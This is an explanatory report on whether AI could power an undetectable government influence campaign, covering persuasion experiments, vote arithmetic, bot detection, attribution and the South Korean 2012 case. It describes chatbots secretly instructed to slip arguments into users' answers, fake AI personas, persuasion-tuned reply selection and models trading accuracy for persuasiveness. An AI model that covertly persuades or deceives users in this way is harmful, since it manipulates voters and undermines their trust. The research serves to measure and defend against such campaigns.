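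There is much less evidence that these campaigns have an effect than that they take place. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* describes the June campaign's results as "basically nothing". IntelEye says its agents weren't very successful at drawing engagement. DiResta's review leaves open whether such campaigns influence public opinion at all. More skilful campaigns might have escaped detection, which is a reason for caution about the record but not evidence that successful campaigns exist.

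Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, attributed the weak results in 2024 to the difficulty of getting content in front of people in a way that seems credible. AI helps operators produce more text and better translations, he told Michigan Public (2024), but they still face this problem. The Reddit personas avoided it by joining a forum that already had an audience. Agents that reply in existing local groups could do the same, which is one reason the failures of 2024 may not predict how later campaigns perform.

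Researchers may also have been wrong to measure whether propaganda changes beliefs rather than what people talk about. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes work by Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who followed a Russian campaign's fabricated stories about Ukraine's president through social media and into Google searches. They studied changes in what people talked about, which are easier to detect than changes of belief. An incumbent who is trusted on hospitals and distrusted on crime could gain from a month of talk about hospitals, even if the invented residents persuaded no one. Search data can't show how many votes the incumbent would gain.

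## How far AI persuasion can change views and votes

Leaks and company reports can reveal that somebody ran fake accounts, but not how readers would have voted without them. Experiments can get closer to measuring the effect of persuasion because researchers randomly assign some people to talk with a model that argues for a position and others to talk with one about an unrelated topic. A large difference between the two groups' opinions then almost certainly comes from the argument.

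Most of these experiments test overt persuasion, where a conversation is openly devoted to changing one view, rather than stealth persuasion, where the AI slips arguments into its answers during ordinary use. They also measure success in different ways. Many report the average change in people's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, so a 10-point gain could mean that everyone agreed slightly more and nobody changed sides. Others report the percentage of people who would back a proposal or candidate, which is the figure needed to estimate votes.

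### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written.

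Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points on the 100-point scale. Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, made more difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, about equal in size but with different post-training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

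Hackenburg and colleagues also built something like a small Clogger. They trained a model to predict opinion change, using 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This kind of post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. It increased the opinion change produced by a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but added less than a point for the frontier models of the time. Paid survey participants will report their opinions, if not their votes, which provides some of the feedback Clogger would lack.

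If a small free model can catch up with a much larger one, an incumbent's exclusive access to the best model may be less of an advantage than it seems. But the opposition would still need tens of thousands of conversations to train on, and a government could keep its own training methods secret.

Telling a model to supply facts and evidence also made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than the plain instruction. Personalisation, which Fung and Lessig expected to be one of Clogger's main strengths, added less than half a point on average. A government's tax and health records might therefore do little to improve its arguments. They might still help it decide whom to contact, which the experiments did not test.

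More persuasive models were often less accurate. An AI model, whose fact-checking professionals validated on a sample, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to make facts up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly seems to get more of them wrong, and people respond to the number of claims.

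Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They estimate that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

A government can already hire people to persuade the public, so it matters whether AI does the job better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with five groups of people in text conversations about UK policy. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. One group consisted of elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and competed for prizes of up to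 £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, on a 100-point scale | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours studying the AI that beat them, including what it would have said in their place. The figures in the last row don't add up like those in the other rows because the lead comes from a comparison within a single experiment.

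AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the models lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters.

That result applies to the president's campaign because the invented nurse wouldn't pass for a nurse if she answered a neighbour within a second, in 300 words, many times a day. If she writes like a person, she probably loses most of AI's advantage over a skilled human. She would still argue about as well as a champion debater, and the president's office could run thousands of accounts like hers without hiring anyone.

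### Candidates, petitions and turnout

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion in the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the US experiment, 2,306 people talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video advertisements in 2016 and 2020, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

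Stated voting intentions changed less. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with a model arguing for her, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with a model arguing for him. The gains were larger in Canada, at 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre, but Poilievre's fell to 2.5 points when the model was instructed to avoid facts. All these figures compare answers before and after a conversation, without a comparison group that discussed a neutral topic. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*.

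To study turnout, Lin and colleagues also instructed the models to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the rival's supporters. Encouragement worked a little, with supporters rating themselves about 2.5 points more likely to vote. Discouragement had no significant effect on either side, which makes it seem less likely that the invented welder would succeed in making staying at home seem reasonable to opposition voters. But he would set an example as one of their own who has lost heart, and nobody has tested that approach.

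Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that the effects would appear in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models with standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

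In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to act, which takes more effort than telling a survey that they might vote differently. They recruited 14,779 UK adults and had models urge them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

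The models and instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Factual arguments were among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from those who already had. A campaign that wants votes therefore has to win over opponents and mobilize its own supporters, and a model that is good at one may be mediocre at the other.

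### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

All these participants had agreed to discuss a subject the researchers chose. In ordinary life, most people usually ask chatbots about things like recipes or spreadsheets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the AI has to wait for a chance to persuade.

Researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and image tools, powered by DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After about four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group, of 1,422 people, got a chatbot with a secret instruction. The second, of 1,106, kept the unmodified version. The remaining 632 also kept the unmodified version, but at the end had one overtly persuasive conversation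 with a different chatbot inside a survey. All participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The subject was universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. The secret instruction was to argue against the user's existing view of it. The model could do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only after the conversation had touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally in talk about money and work.

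The chatbot had far fewer openings to mention basic income than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the stealth group had still seen no mention by the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved the average person's opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while one overt conversation moved it by 0.36. On a five-point scale, those shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points.

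Velez and colleagues converted these results into votes by treating a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal. They counted support as a yes and everything else, including neutral answers, as a no. The overt conversation moved 21% of people in the intended direction, and the stealth version moved 1%. The 95% confidence interval for the stealth figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a useful gain, no effect, or a small backlash.

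The rarity of the stealth arguments explains only part of the gap between the overt and stealth effects. About half the stealth group never heard the chatbot argue its assigned side, and adjusting for this roughly doubles the stealth effect, to 0.068 standard deviations. But people whose conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded. Timing probably matters too, because the survey measured the overt effect within minutes and the stealth effect after days or weeks. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099, though they may differ from other users in ways the experiment didn't control. The stealth arguments were also shorter, at about 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the overt ones.

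Some users became suspicious. The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, and was slightly less inclined to keep using it. More frequent or forceful arguments might have changed more minds, but would also have been easier to notice.

Velez and colleagues say their estimate could be too high for other campaigns because views on a party's candidate would be harder to change than views on basic income, and because they paid people to use the chatbot often. They say it could also be too low because they changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train the model to persuade, and because participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material.

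### What this means for account networks

This experiment closely resembles one form of covert government persuasion, in which officials secretly get a company to slant its popular chatbot. That chatbot would also have few chances to persuade users, because they rarely discuss elections. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the experimental platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, and Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that put elections or voting at about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude. An incumbent who relied on this method would probably gain little unless the company made the chatbot bring up elections unprompted much more often.

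The experiment didn't test anything like the president's 5,000 accounts. The nurse can bring up hospitals without waiting for somebody else to mention them, or join a discussion that residents are already having, as the Reddit personas did. She also has a neighbour's credibility, which a chatbot lacks, and other accounts can back her up. These advantages could make a network more effective than a chatbot that drops hints.

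But a resident can scroll past the nurse's post more easily than he can skip two sentences in the middle of an answer he asked for. Most people who see the post will never reply, and reading it is very different from debating for 14 minutes, the typical length of a conversation in the debater experiments. Those who do reply may be the most politically engaged, whose minds are usually the hardest to change. A network's effect on each person it reaches could fall anywhere between the stealth and overt figures, or below both.

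Campaign texting gives a rough idea of how many strangers will converse with an AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI to hold text conversations with voters, sometimes to change their minds. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a partner at one firm that sells the service said that 2.5 million texts had produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts, though the firm has an incentive to make the number sound large.

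### The arithmetic of a close election

Suppose 6 million people vote and the president's party is on course to lose by 60,000 votes. To win, it needs just over 30,000 voters to switch. If one overt conversation changes 21 votes in 100, the campaign has to talk to about 143,000 people (30,000 ÷ 0.21), or 2.4% of voters. If a conversation changes only 1 vote in 100, the campaign has to talk to 3 million people, half of all voters.

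The same proportions apply in one of the president's target districts, where 200,000 people vote and the margin is 2,000. Assuming the higher effect, the campaign needs about 4,800 conversations. AI agents running 250 accounts could easily handle that many, at about 19 per account. The main constraint is finding 4,800 residents who will argue with a stranger long enough to be persuaded.

Reach is therefore the first constraint. At the texting firm's rate of one conversation per hundred messages, texting all 6 million voters once would produce 60,000 conversations and, with a 21-point effect, 12,600 switches, well short of the 30,000 needed. A network active in local groups might find more people willing to talk, but it would need more than twice as many conversations as the texts would produce.

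The 1-point stealth figure already allows for people the chatbot never reached, but its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Across 3 million people, an effect of 3.7 points would produce 111,000 switches, nearly four times as many as the president needs, while an effect of −1.6 points would send 48,000 votes the other way. An official could not tell from this experiment whether such a campaign would help.

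The effects of AI persuasion fade, so conversations held early in a campaign have less influence by election day. In the experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the candidate experiments, about a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the debater experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign could avoid most of the decay by waiting until the last few weeks, but it would then have to fit all its conversations into the period when voters hear most from everyone else.

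Partisan loyalty reduces the effect further. The 21-point gain was on a policy associated with neither US party, whereas the Harris conversations gained 2.1 points. The table applies these figures to the same election. It overstates the campaign's effect by counting every gain as a switch from the other side, which closes the gap by two votes, while winning over someone who would not have voted closes it by only one.

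| Assumption | Effect on the vote, in percentage points | People who must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Overt conversation about a policy, just before the vote | 21 | 143,000 |
| The same conversation a month earlier, with 40% of the effect left | 8.4 | 357,000 |
| Stealth, at the top of its confidence interval | 3.7 | 811,000 |
| Overt conversation about a US candidate, just before the vote | 2.1 | 1.4 million |
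| Stealth, central estimate | 1 | 3 million |
| Candidate conversation a month earlier, with 40% left | 0.85 | 3.5 million |
| Stealth, at the bottom of its confidence interval | −1.6 | The campaign loses votes |

The first row makes the danger look greatest, but it is also the least like a contest between two known candidates. For the president, the row about a US candidate is a better starting point. By that row's figures, a covert campaign would need to have a real conversation with nearly a quarter of all voters shortly before polling day, which no fake account network is known to have achieved.

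The opposition will also talk to these voters. If its campaign wins back half of the voters the president's accounts persuade, the president needs twice as many conversations. The opposition can win them back without knowing that the nurse is fake, by making its own case about hospitals. Both sides can buy AI texting services, and the models in the debater experiments did not rely on secret data about the participants.

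Warnings may also help. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. Telling people beforehand that the model's training data leaned towards the other party made it less persuasive. An opposition that suspects a fake network could issue a similar warning, but voters would have to work out for themselves which of their apparent neighbours were fake.

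### Why most campaigns change so few votes

Sceptics point out that political campaigns have long spent huge sums and changed few minds. Simon and Altay note that the 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion. They cite a 2017 study by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman that pooled 40 field experiments on American general elections and added nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero.

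Repetition doesn't seem to help much. In another experiment that Simon and Altay describe, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. Removing political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no measurable effect on their turnout or their opinion of the candidates.

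Part of the explanation is that most voters have made up their minds before the campaign begins. Many form a party loyalty early in life and judge new information through it. Simon and Altay also argue that people are less gullible than others suppose. On average, people are good at recognising false news, and when they err, they tend to doubt true stories. If anything, they give too little weight to what others tell them. A tool that writes better messages doesn't remove these obstacles.

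Simon and Altay published their argument in July 2025, before most of the experiments described here. Simon has since stood by the conclusion. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he accepts that models can persuade but says of AI skewing election results, "It isn't even close." He worries more that AI will gradually weaken trust in institutions.

The stealth experiment supports the sceptics more than anything published before it. AI moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations in a survey but by only 0.034 in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues compare the smaller effect with that of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate.

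However, advertising is an imperfect guide to AI conversation because an advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections. In the experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation persuaded more than a fixed message, although some smaller studies had not found this. The past campaigns were also open, so voters could discount them as propaganda. These differences are reasons not to assume that a covert AI campaign would have no effect just because the average advertisement had none, but they don't show that it would succeed.

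A small shift in votes can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million in 2000. If 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won the state. At the 2.1-point candidate effect, that would have taken fewer than 13,000 conversations. But nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be so close. A campaign has to spread its effort over every place that might be decisive, and in most of them the final margin will be too large for that effort to change the result.

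Existing experiments are also too small to rule out an effect that could change the election result. In this example, the president needs a half-point switch. The stealth estimate came from 2,566 people, but researchers using the same design would need roughly 73,000 to tell a half-point effect from zero, because uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

Raising turnout among supporters may be easier than changing voters' preferences. The petition experiments found that AI was good at getting existing supporters to act, the US candidate experiment raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting, and the eight-month advertising campaign had a small but real effect on who voted. But an extra supporter's vote shifts the margin by only half as much as a switched vote, so the president would need 60,000 extra supporters to vote. Among supporters who were not already certain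 to vote, Lin and colleagues found that talking to a model that backed their candidate, rather than one that backed the rival, raised their stated likelihood of voting by about 4 to 5 points. If turnout rose by as much as those statements imply, the president's accounts would have to talk to between 1.2 and 1.5 million such supporters, and a party that expects about 3 million votes may not have that many.

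## What it would mean for a campaign to be undetectable

A campaign that has to talk to more than a million people gives each of them a chance to notice something odd. Whether it counts as undetectable depends on who is looking and what they want to find out. For the president's 5,000 accounts, the word could mean any of four things:

1. Readers can't tell that the nurse isn't a real person.
2. The social media platform can't pick out the network from its genuine users.
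3. Nobody can attribute the network to the government.
4. Nobody can prove the government's role before the vote.

A campaign can fail at one of these and succeed at another. Residents might believe the nurse is real even though the platform has linked her account to hundreds of others. Or they might realize she is fake and report her without suspecting the president's office. A historian might find the office's records ten years later, after the president has served another term.

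The campaign doesn't have to be completely secret to count as undetectable in this scenario. The nurse has to convince the people she talks to, and the platform has to leave enough accounts running for long enough to sway voters. Beyond that, the president only needs no one to be able to prove who is behind the accounts before election day.

### What readers can tell

People who read a single piece of text are bad at judging whether AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions and were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. In another study, using text from the much older GPT-3, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use language models every day for their own writing do much better.

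*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that readers correctly identified 67.3% of human-written posts but only 43.0% of AI-altered ones. They tended to assume that a person had written the post, which would help a covert campaign using AI go unnoticed.

But these experiments test whether people can recognise AI text, not whether they can recognise a fake person, and plenty of real nurses ask a chatbot to tidy up their posts. Residents also have more than one post to judge by, since they can read the nurse's older comments, ask which ward she works on and compare notes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) suggests that groups may still detect AI-generated media when individuals can't. However, the r/ChangeMyView community did not detect the Zurich personas, and its moderators learned about them from the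 researchers after months of posting.

### How platforms and investigators look

Platforms and outside investigators have other evidence, and each kind can answer different questions.

| Evidence | What investigators examine | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Account features | Age of the account, profile details, posting history | One account is probably artificial |
| Coordination | Accounts that act together more often than chance would explain | Many accounts probably belong to one network |
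| Provenance and identity checks | Proof that a real person holds an account, or a record of where a video came from | Whether the account or video is genuine |
| Technical traces | Login records, web domains, payments, AI companies' usage logs | Who operates the network |
| Leaks | Internal messages, contracts, witnesses | Who ordered the campaign, and why |

Looking for coordination is usually the best way to find a network. If two unrelated residents each comment on 10% of 200 local discussions, they should both appear in about two by chance (200 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they both appear in fifteen, something probably connects them. The connection may be innocent, since two people who care about the hospital will keep meeting in discussions about it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that genuine grassroots campaigns often come in bursts and are hard to tell from organised fakes. They also expect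 AI agents' more varied behaviour to make coordination harder to detect.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector that uses an account's text and behaviour to identify bots driven by language models, with up to 98.46% accuracy. However, *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests often make detectors look better than they are, because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. It would be fairer to compare bots with people who post as often as they do, and to train the detector on one election and test it on a later one. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated network run by language models.

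Identity checks avoid having to guess from behaviour. Schroeder and colleagues consider them among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but note that millions of people online lack identification, and that dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity. They suggest letting people verify that they are human and then post anonymously. Identity checks are also a problem when the government is the suspect, because it issues most of the documents they rely on.

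### Why most flagged accounts can belong to real people

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it searches a large population for something rare. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts and 0.5% of them are artificial. Its detector catches 95% of the artificial accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial accounts | 47,500 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
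| Real people | 99,500 | 9,850,500 | 9,950,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | 9,853,000 | 10,000,000 |

About two thirds of the flagged accounts (99,500 of 147,000) belong to real people. Real users outnumber artificial accounts 199 to 1, so the 1% of real users that the detector wrongly flags outnumber the artificial accounts it catches.

The president's network is harder to identify. If its 5,000 accounts are the only artificial ones among the 10 million, the same detector catches 4,750 of them but also flags 99,950 real people, so fewer than one in twenty flagged accounts is fake. A single accuracy figure can hide this problem, since a detector that called every account human would be 99.95% accurate here and find none of the fake ones.

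A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the original example, running another test with the same error rates on the 147,000 flagged accounts would still flag 45,125 artificial ones but only 995 real people. In practice, the mistakes tend to overlap. Both tests might flag a retired man who posts forty times a day about the hospital and uses AI to fix his spelling.

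The platform also has to decide what to do with flagged accounts. Asking 99,500 people to confirm that they are human would be a nuisance, but suspending them a week before an election would silence far more genuine voters than the president has fake accounts.

### Tracing a campaign to its own government

A platform can remove the right accounts without knowing who ran them. Investigators have identified the operators of foreign campaigns, largely by using state powers. Four months before the 2024 presidential election, the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 accounts on X belonging to a Russian bot farm. The operators had used AI to help create fictitious people, many of them supposedly American. According to the department, the Russian state news network RT developed the system and the FSB, Russia's security service, ran it.

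The department had a search warrant for the accounts. The FBI, a US military cyber unit, and Canadian and Dutch agencies published a technical description of the system so that platforms and researchers could look for more of it. X voluntarily suspended the remaining accounts.

If the 968 accounts had belonged to the president's office, the investigation might never have started. A judge can approve a warrant only if prosecutors ask for one, and prosecutors work for the executive. Journalists and university researchers can study public posts without anyone's permission, but they can't compel a platform to hand over login records or a bank to reveal who paid a contractor.

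Foreign intelligence services might find out, as the Canadian and Dutch agencies could have. But if one accused the president of running fake voters, the president could call the accusation an attempt to interfere in the election.

Motive is also weak evidence of who ran the accounts. Party volunteers, wealthy donors and foreign governments might all want the president's party to win, so showing that the accounts helped it would not show that officials ran them. Even identifying the operator may not show whether a government was behind the accounts. Reporters traced the Israeli accounts to IntelEye but did not establish whether it had a government client.

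### The US offices that tracked foreign influence

Since early 2025 the US government has closed or reduced most of the offices that specialised in this work. That February, Attorney General Pamela Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In her memo, quoted by FARA.us, a site about the law on foreign agents, Bondi wrote that the change would free resources and end "risks of further weaponization". The memo also limited criminal charges against unregistered foreign agents to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The administration shut the State Department's Global Engagement Center the same year.

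In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced it was moving the core work of its Foreign Malign Influence Center into other units. By law the centre cannot formally close before 2028, but a researcher at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, said it was ending "in all but name", according to Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*.

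ODNI's stated reasons were that other intelligence units already did the work and that the previous administration had used the centre to justify censoring its opponents. It alleged that the centre's predecessor had coordinated with Twitter and other platforms over a 2020 newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* disputes this account, saying that the centre never recommended censoring anyone and that it exposed Iranian efforts to hurt Donald Trump as well as Russian ones to help him. ODNI's general worry is still reasonable, because an office that decides which political posts are inauthentic could abuse that role.

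The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has also withdrawn from much of its election work. In 2024 it ran a war room to share intelligence with state and local officials and warned the public about foreign disinformation. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the agency would be largely absent from the 2026 vote. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, report that the president's 2027 budget would cut CISA's funding by another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs.

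Some election defence work has moved to the military and the states. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise election defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*). States have started to build their own networks (Johnson, 2026, *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*).

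None of the federal offices had the job of watching the president. Their decline matters here mainly because specialists with access to intelligence would be well placed to contradict an incumbent who blamed a foreign power for the fake accounts. Military agencies might have the same expertise, but they also report to the president.

### The Talarico video

A case from October 2026 shows how little protection early exposure can give. James Talarico, a former teacher, was the Democratic candidate for a US Senate seat in Texas. On October 20, the day after early voting began there, an X account posted videos in which a man calling himself Zyon Lewis accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him at school in 2012.

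Lewis is a real former student of Talarico's, but he had nothing to do with the videos. The next day he told Lead Stories that the videos were "very bad AI" and that Talarico had been a great teacher (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). An automated detector rated the two videos 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated.

More than 850,000 people had viewed the video by the time X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. That figure may be too high, since Russian operators have used bots to inflate view counts on other fake videos. Almost a day after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when asked about it. Google's AI Overview also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the accusation. Chatbots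 are especially prone to repeating false claims in the first hours, before anyone has published a reliable rebuttal.

Researchers also quickly identified a probable source. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, was among those that connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that has long used fake whistleblowers. Sellers (2026), in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video*, reports that the story closely matched a 2024 hoax linked to the same group, in which a supposed former student accused the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz. About 15 marketing bots reposted the new accusation before larger political accounts shared it.

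The fake failed almost at once by most of the standards above. Reporters exposed it within a day, and researchers linked it to a known group two weeks before election day. Some Texans could still have seen it and voted before hearing the correction. Nobody has shown how many votes it changed, if any.

The president's network would be harder to expose in this way. The video made a specific accusation about two real people, so a reporter could call one of them, but there is nobody to call about an invented nurse who worries about hospital beds. Researchers could also compare the video with Storm-1516's past work, and a government running its first campaign would have none.

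The US intelligence agencies had their own information about Russian activity. On October 21 Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, told reporters that Russia was targeting Democratic candidates. They had requested a briefing from the director of national intelligence, as Landay (2026) reports in *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, but it was classified and they could not share the details. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that the two lawmakers said their access had improved under the current director, Jay Clayton. Such briefings are a check because opposition politicians can obtain information that the public lacks and tell voters its main conclusion. If the president were running the covert campaign, though,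 they would have to request that information from someone the president had appointed.

### False accusations

Fear of hidden networks can do harm even where no network exists. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. X users soon claimed that accounts supporting Trump, Reform UK and the German party AfD had gone silent because Russians had been running them. Six of their posts drew 6.3 million views. A Czech member of the European Parliament made a similar claim about the AfD, and the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated it.

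Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* checked the claims against Graphika's own records. On the Sunday in question, accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, their Sunday totals rose or fell by as much as 38%. The most-cited chart measured automated traffic from Yandex's network, most of which comes from its search engine's page-indexing software.

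This doesn't show that all those accounts are genuine, but it removes the evidence that they were Russian. Meanwhile, posts telling people that their political opponents were not real had received millions of views. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people can use such accusations to discredit individuals, and that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion. A president facing real protests about hospital closures could dismiss the protesters as bots, and if the platform's detector had flagged some of them by mistake, could cite that as evidence.

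### Can anyone disprove an undetectable threat?

A sceptic can object that the argument for undetectable campaigns is unfalsifiable and deserves no trust, because either result of an investigation would count as support. Finding a covert campaign would count as proof that the danger is real, and finding nothing would count as proof that the campaign was well hidden.

The objection is right about anyone who treats silence as evidence of a campaign. Finding nothing should always make a campaign seem less likely, and a better search should lower the estimate more. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a government is running a covert network, and investigators would find such a network 80% of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%, so the analyst learns very little from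 the search.

Researchers can measure how good a search is. A platform could let an independent team plant harmless test accounts and count how many its staff find. Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors against simulated networks of AI agents, which is safer but less realistic. Election results are much less useful for this, because a half-point shift is smaller than the usual polling error.

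A campaign that goes undetected at the time may still come to light later, when governments lose office, officials retire and talk, and successors open the files. A tip to the opposition exposed South Korea's campaign, and court cases later revealed much more. If many governments with access to frontier models leave power over the coming decades and no such campaign emerges from their records, the danger will have been smaller than it looks now.

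That evidence would come too late to protect any particular election, so it is reasonable to prepare for a covert campaign before anyone has found one. But accusing a government of running one requires evidence about that government, such as payments, login records or witnesses. A narrow or surprising election result is not enough.

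## How many people a covert campaign needs: South Korea in 2012 and what AI changes

South Korean investigators eventually obtained evidence of this kind against their own government. The country's spy agency, the National Intelligence Service (NIS), had posted anonymously in support of the ruling party for at least two years before the presidential election of December 2012. Thousands of people took part. Their campaign gives a rough idea of how many accomplices covert government persuasion needed before modern AI, and which of them AI could replace.

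### How the agency ran its campaign

Won Sei-hoon was director of the NIS from 2009 to 2013, mostly under President Lee Myung-bak, a conservative. *Cyber Squad Chart* (Kwon, 2018) describes a unit that Lee approved in 2009. Its official job was psychological warfare, but its real purpose was to help the right against the opposition. More than 70 full-time officers ran it, and by 2012 it also paid more than 3,500 civilians a total of over $3 million a year, or roughly $900 each, to write comments. An internal inquiry later found that the agency had used up to 30 outside teams that included civilians, according to DW's *S. Korea's spy agency influenced 2012 elections* (2017).

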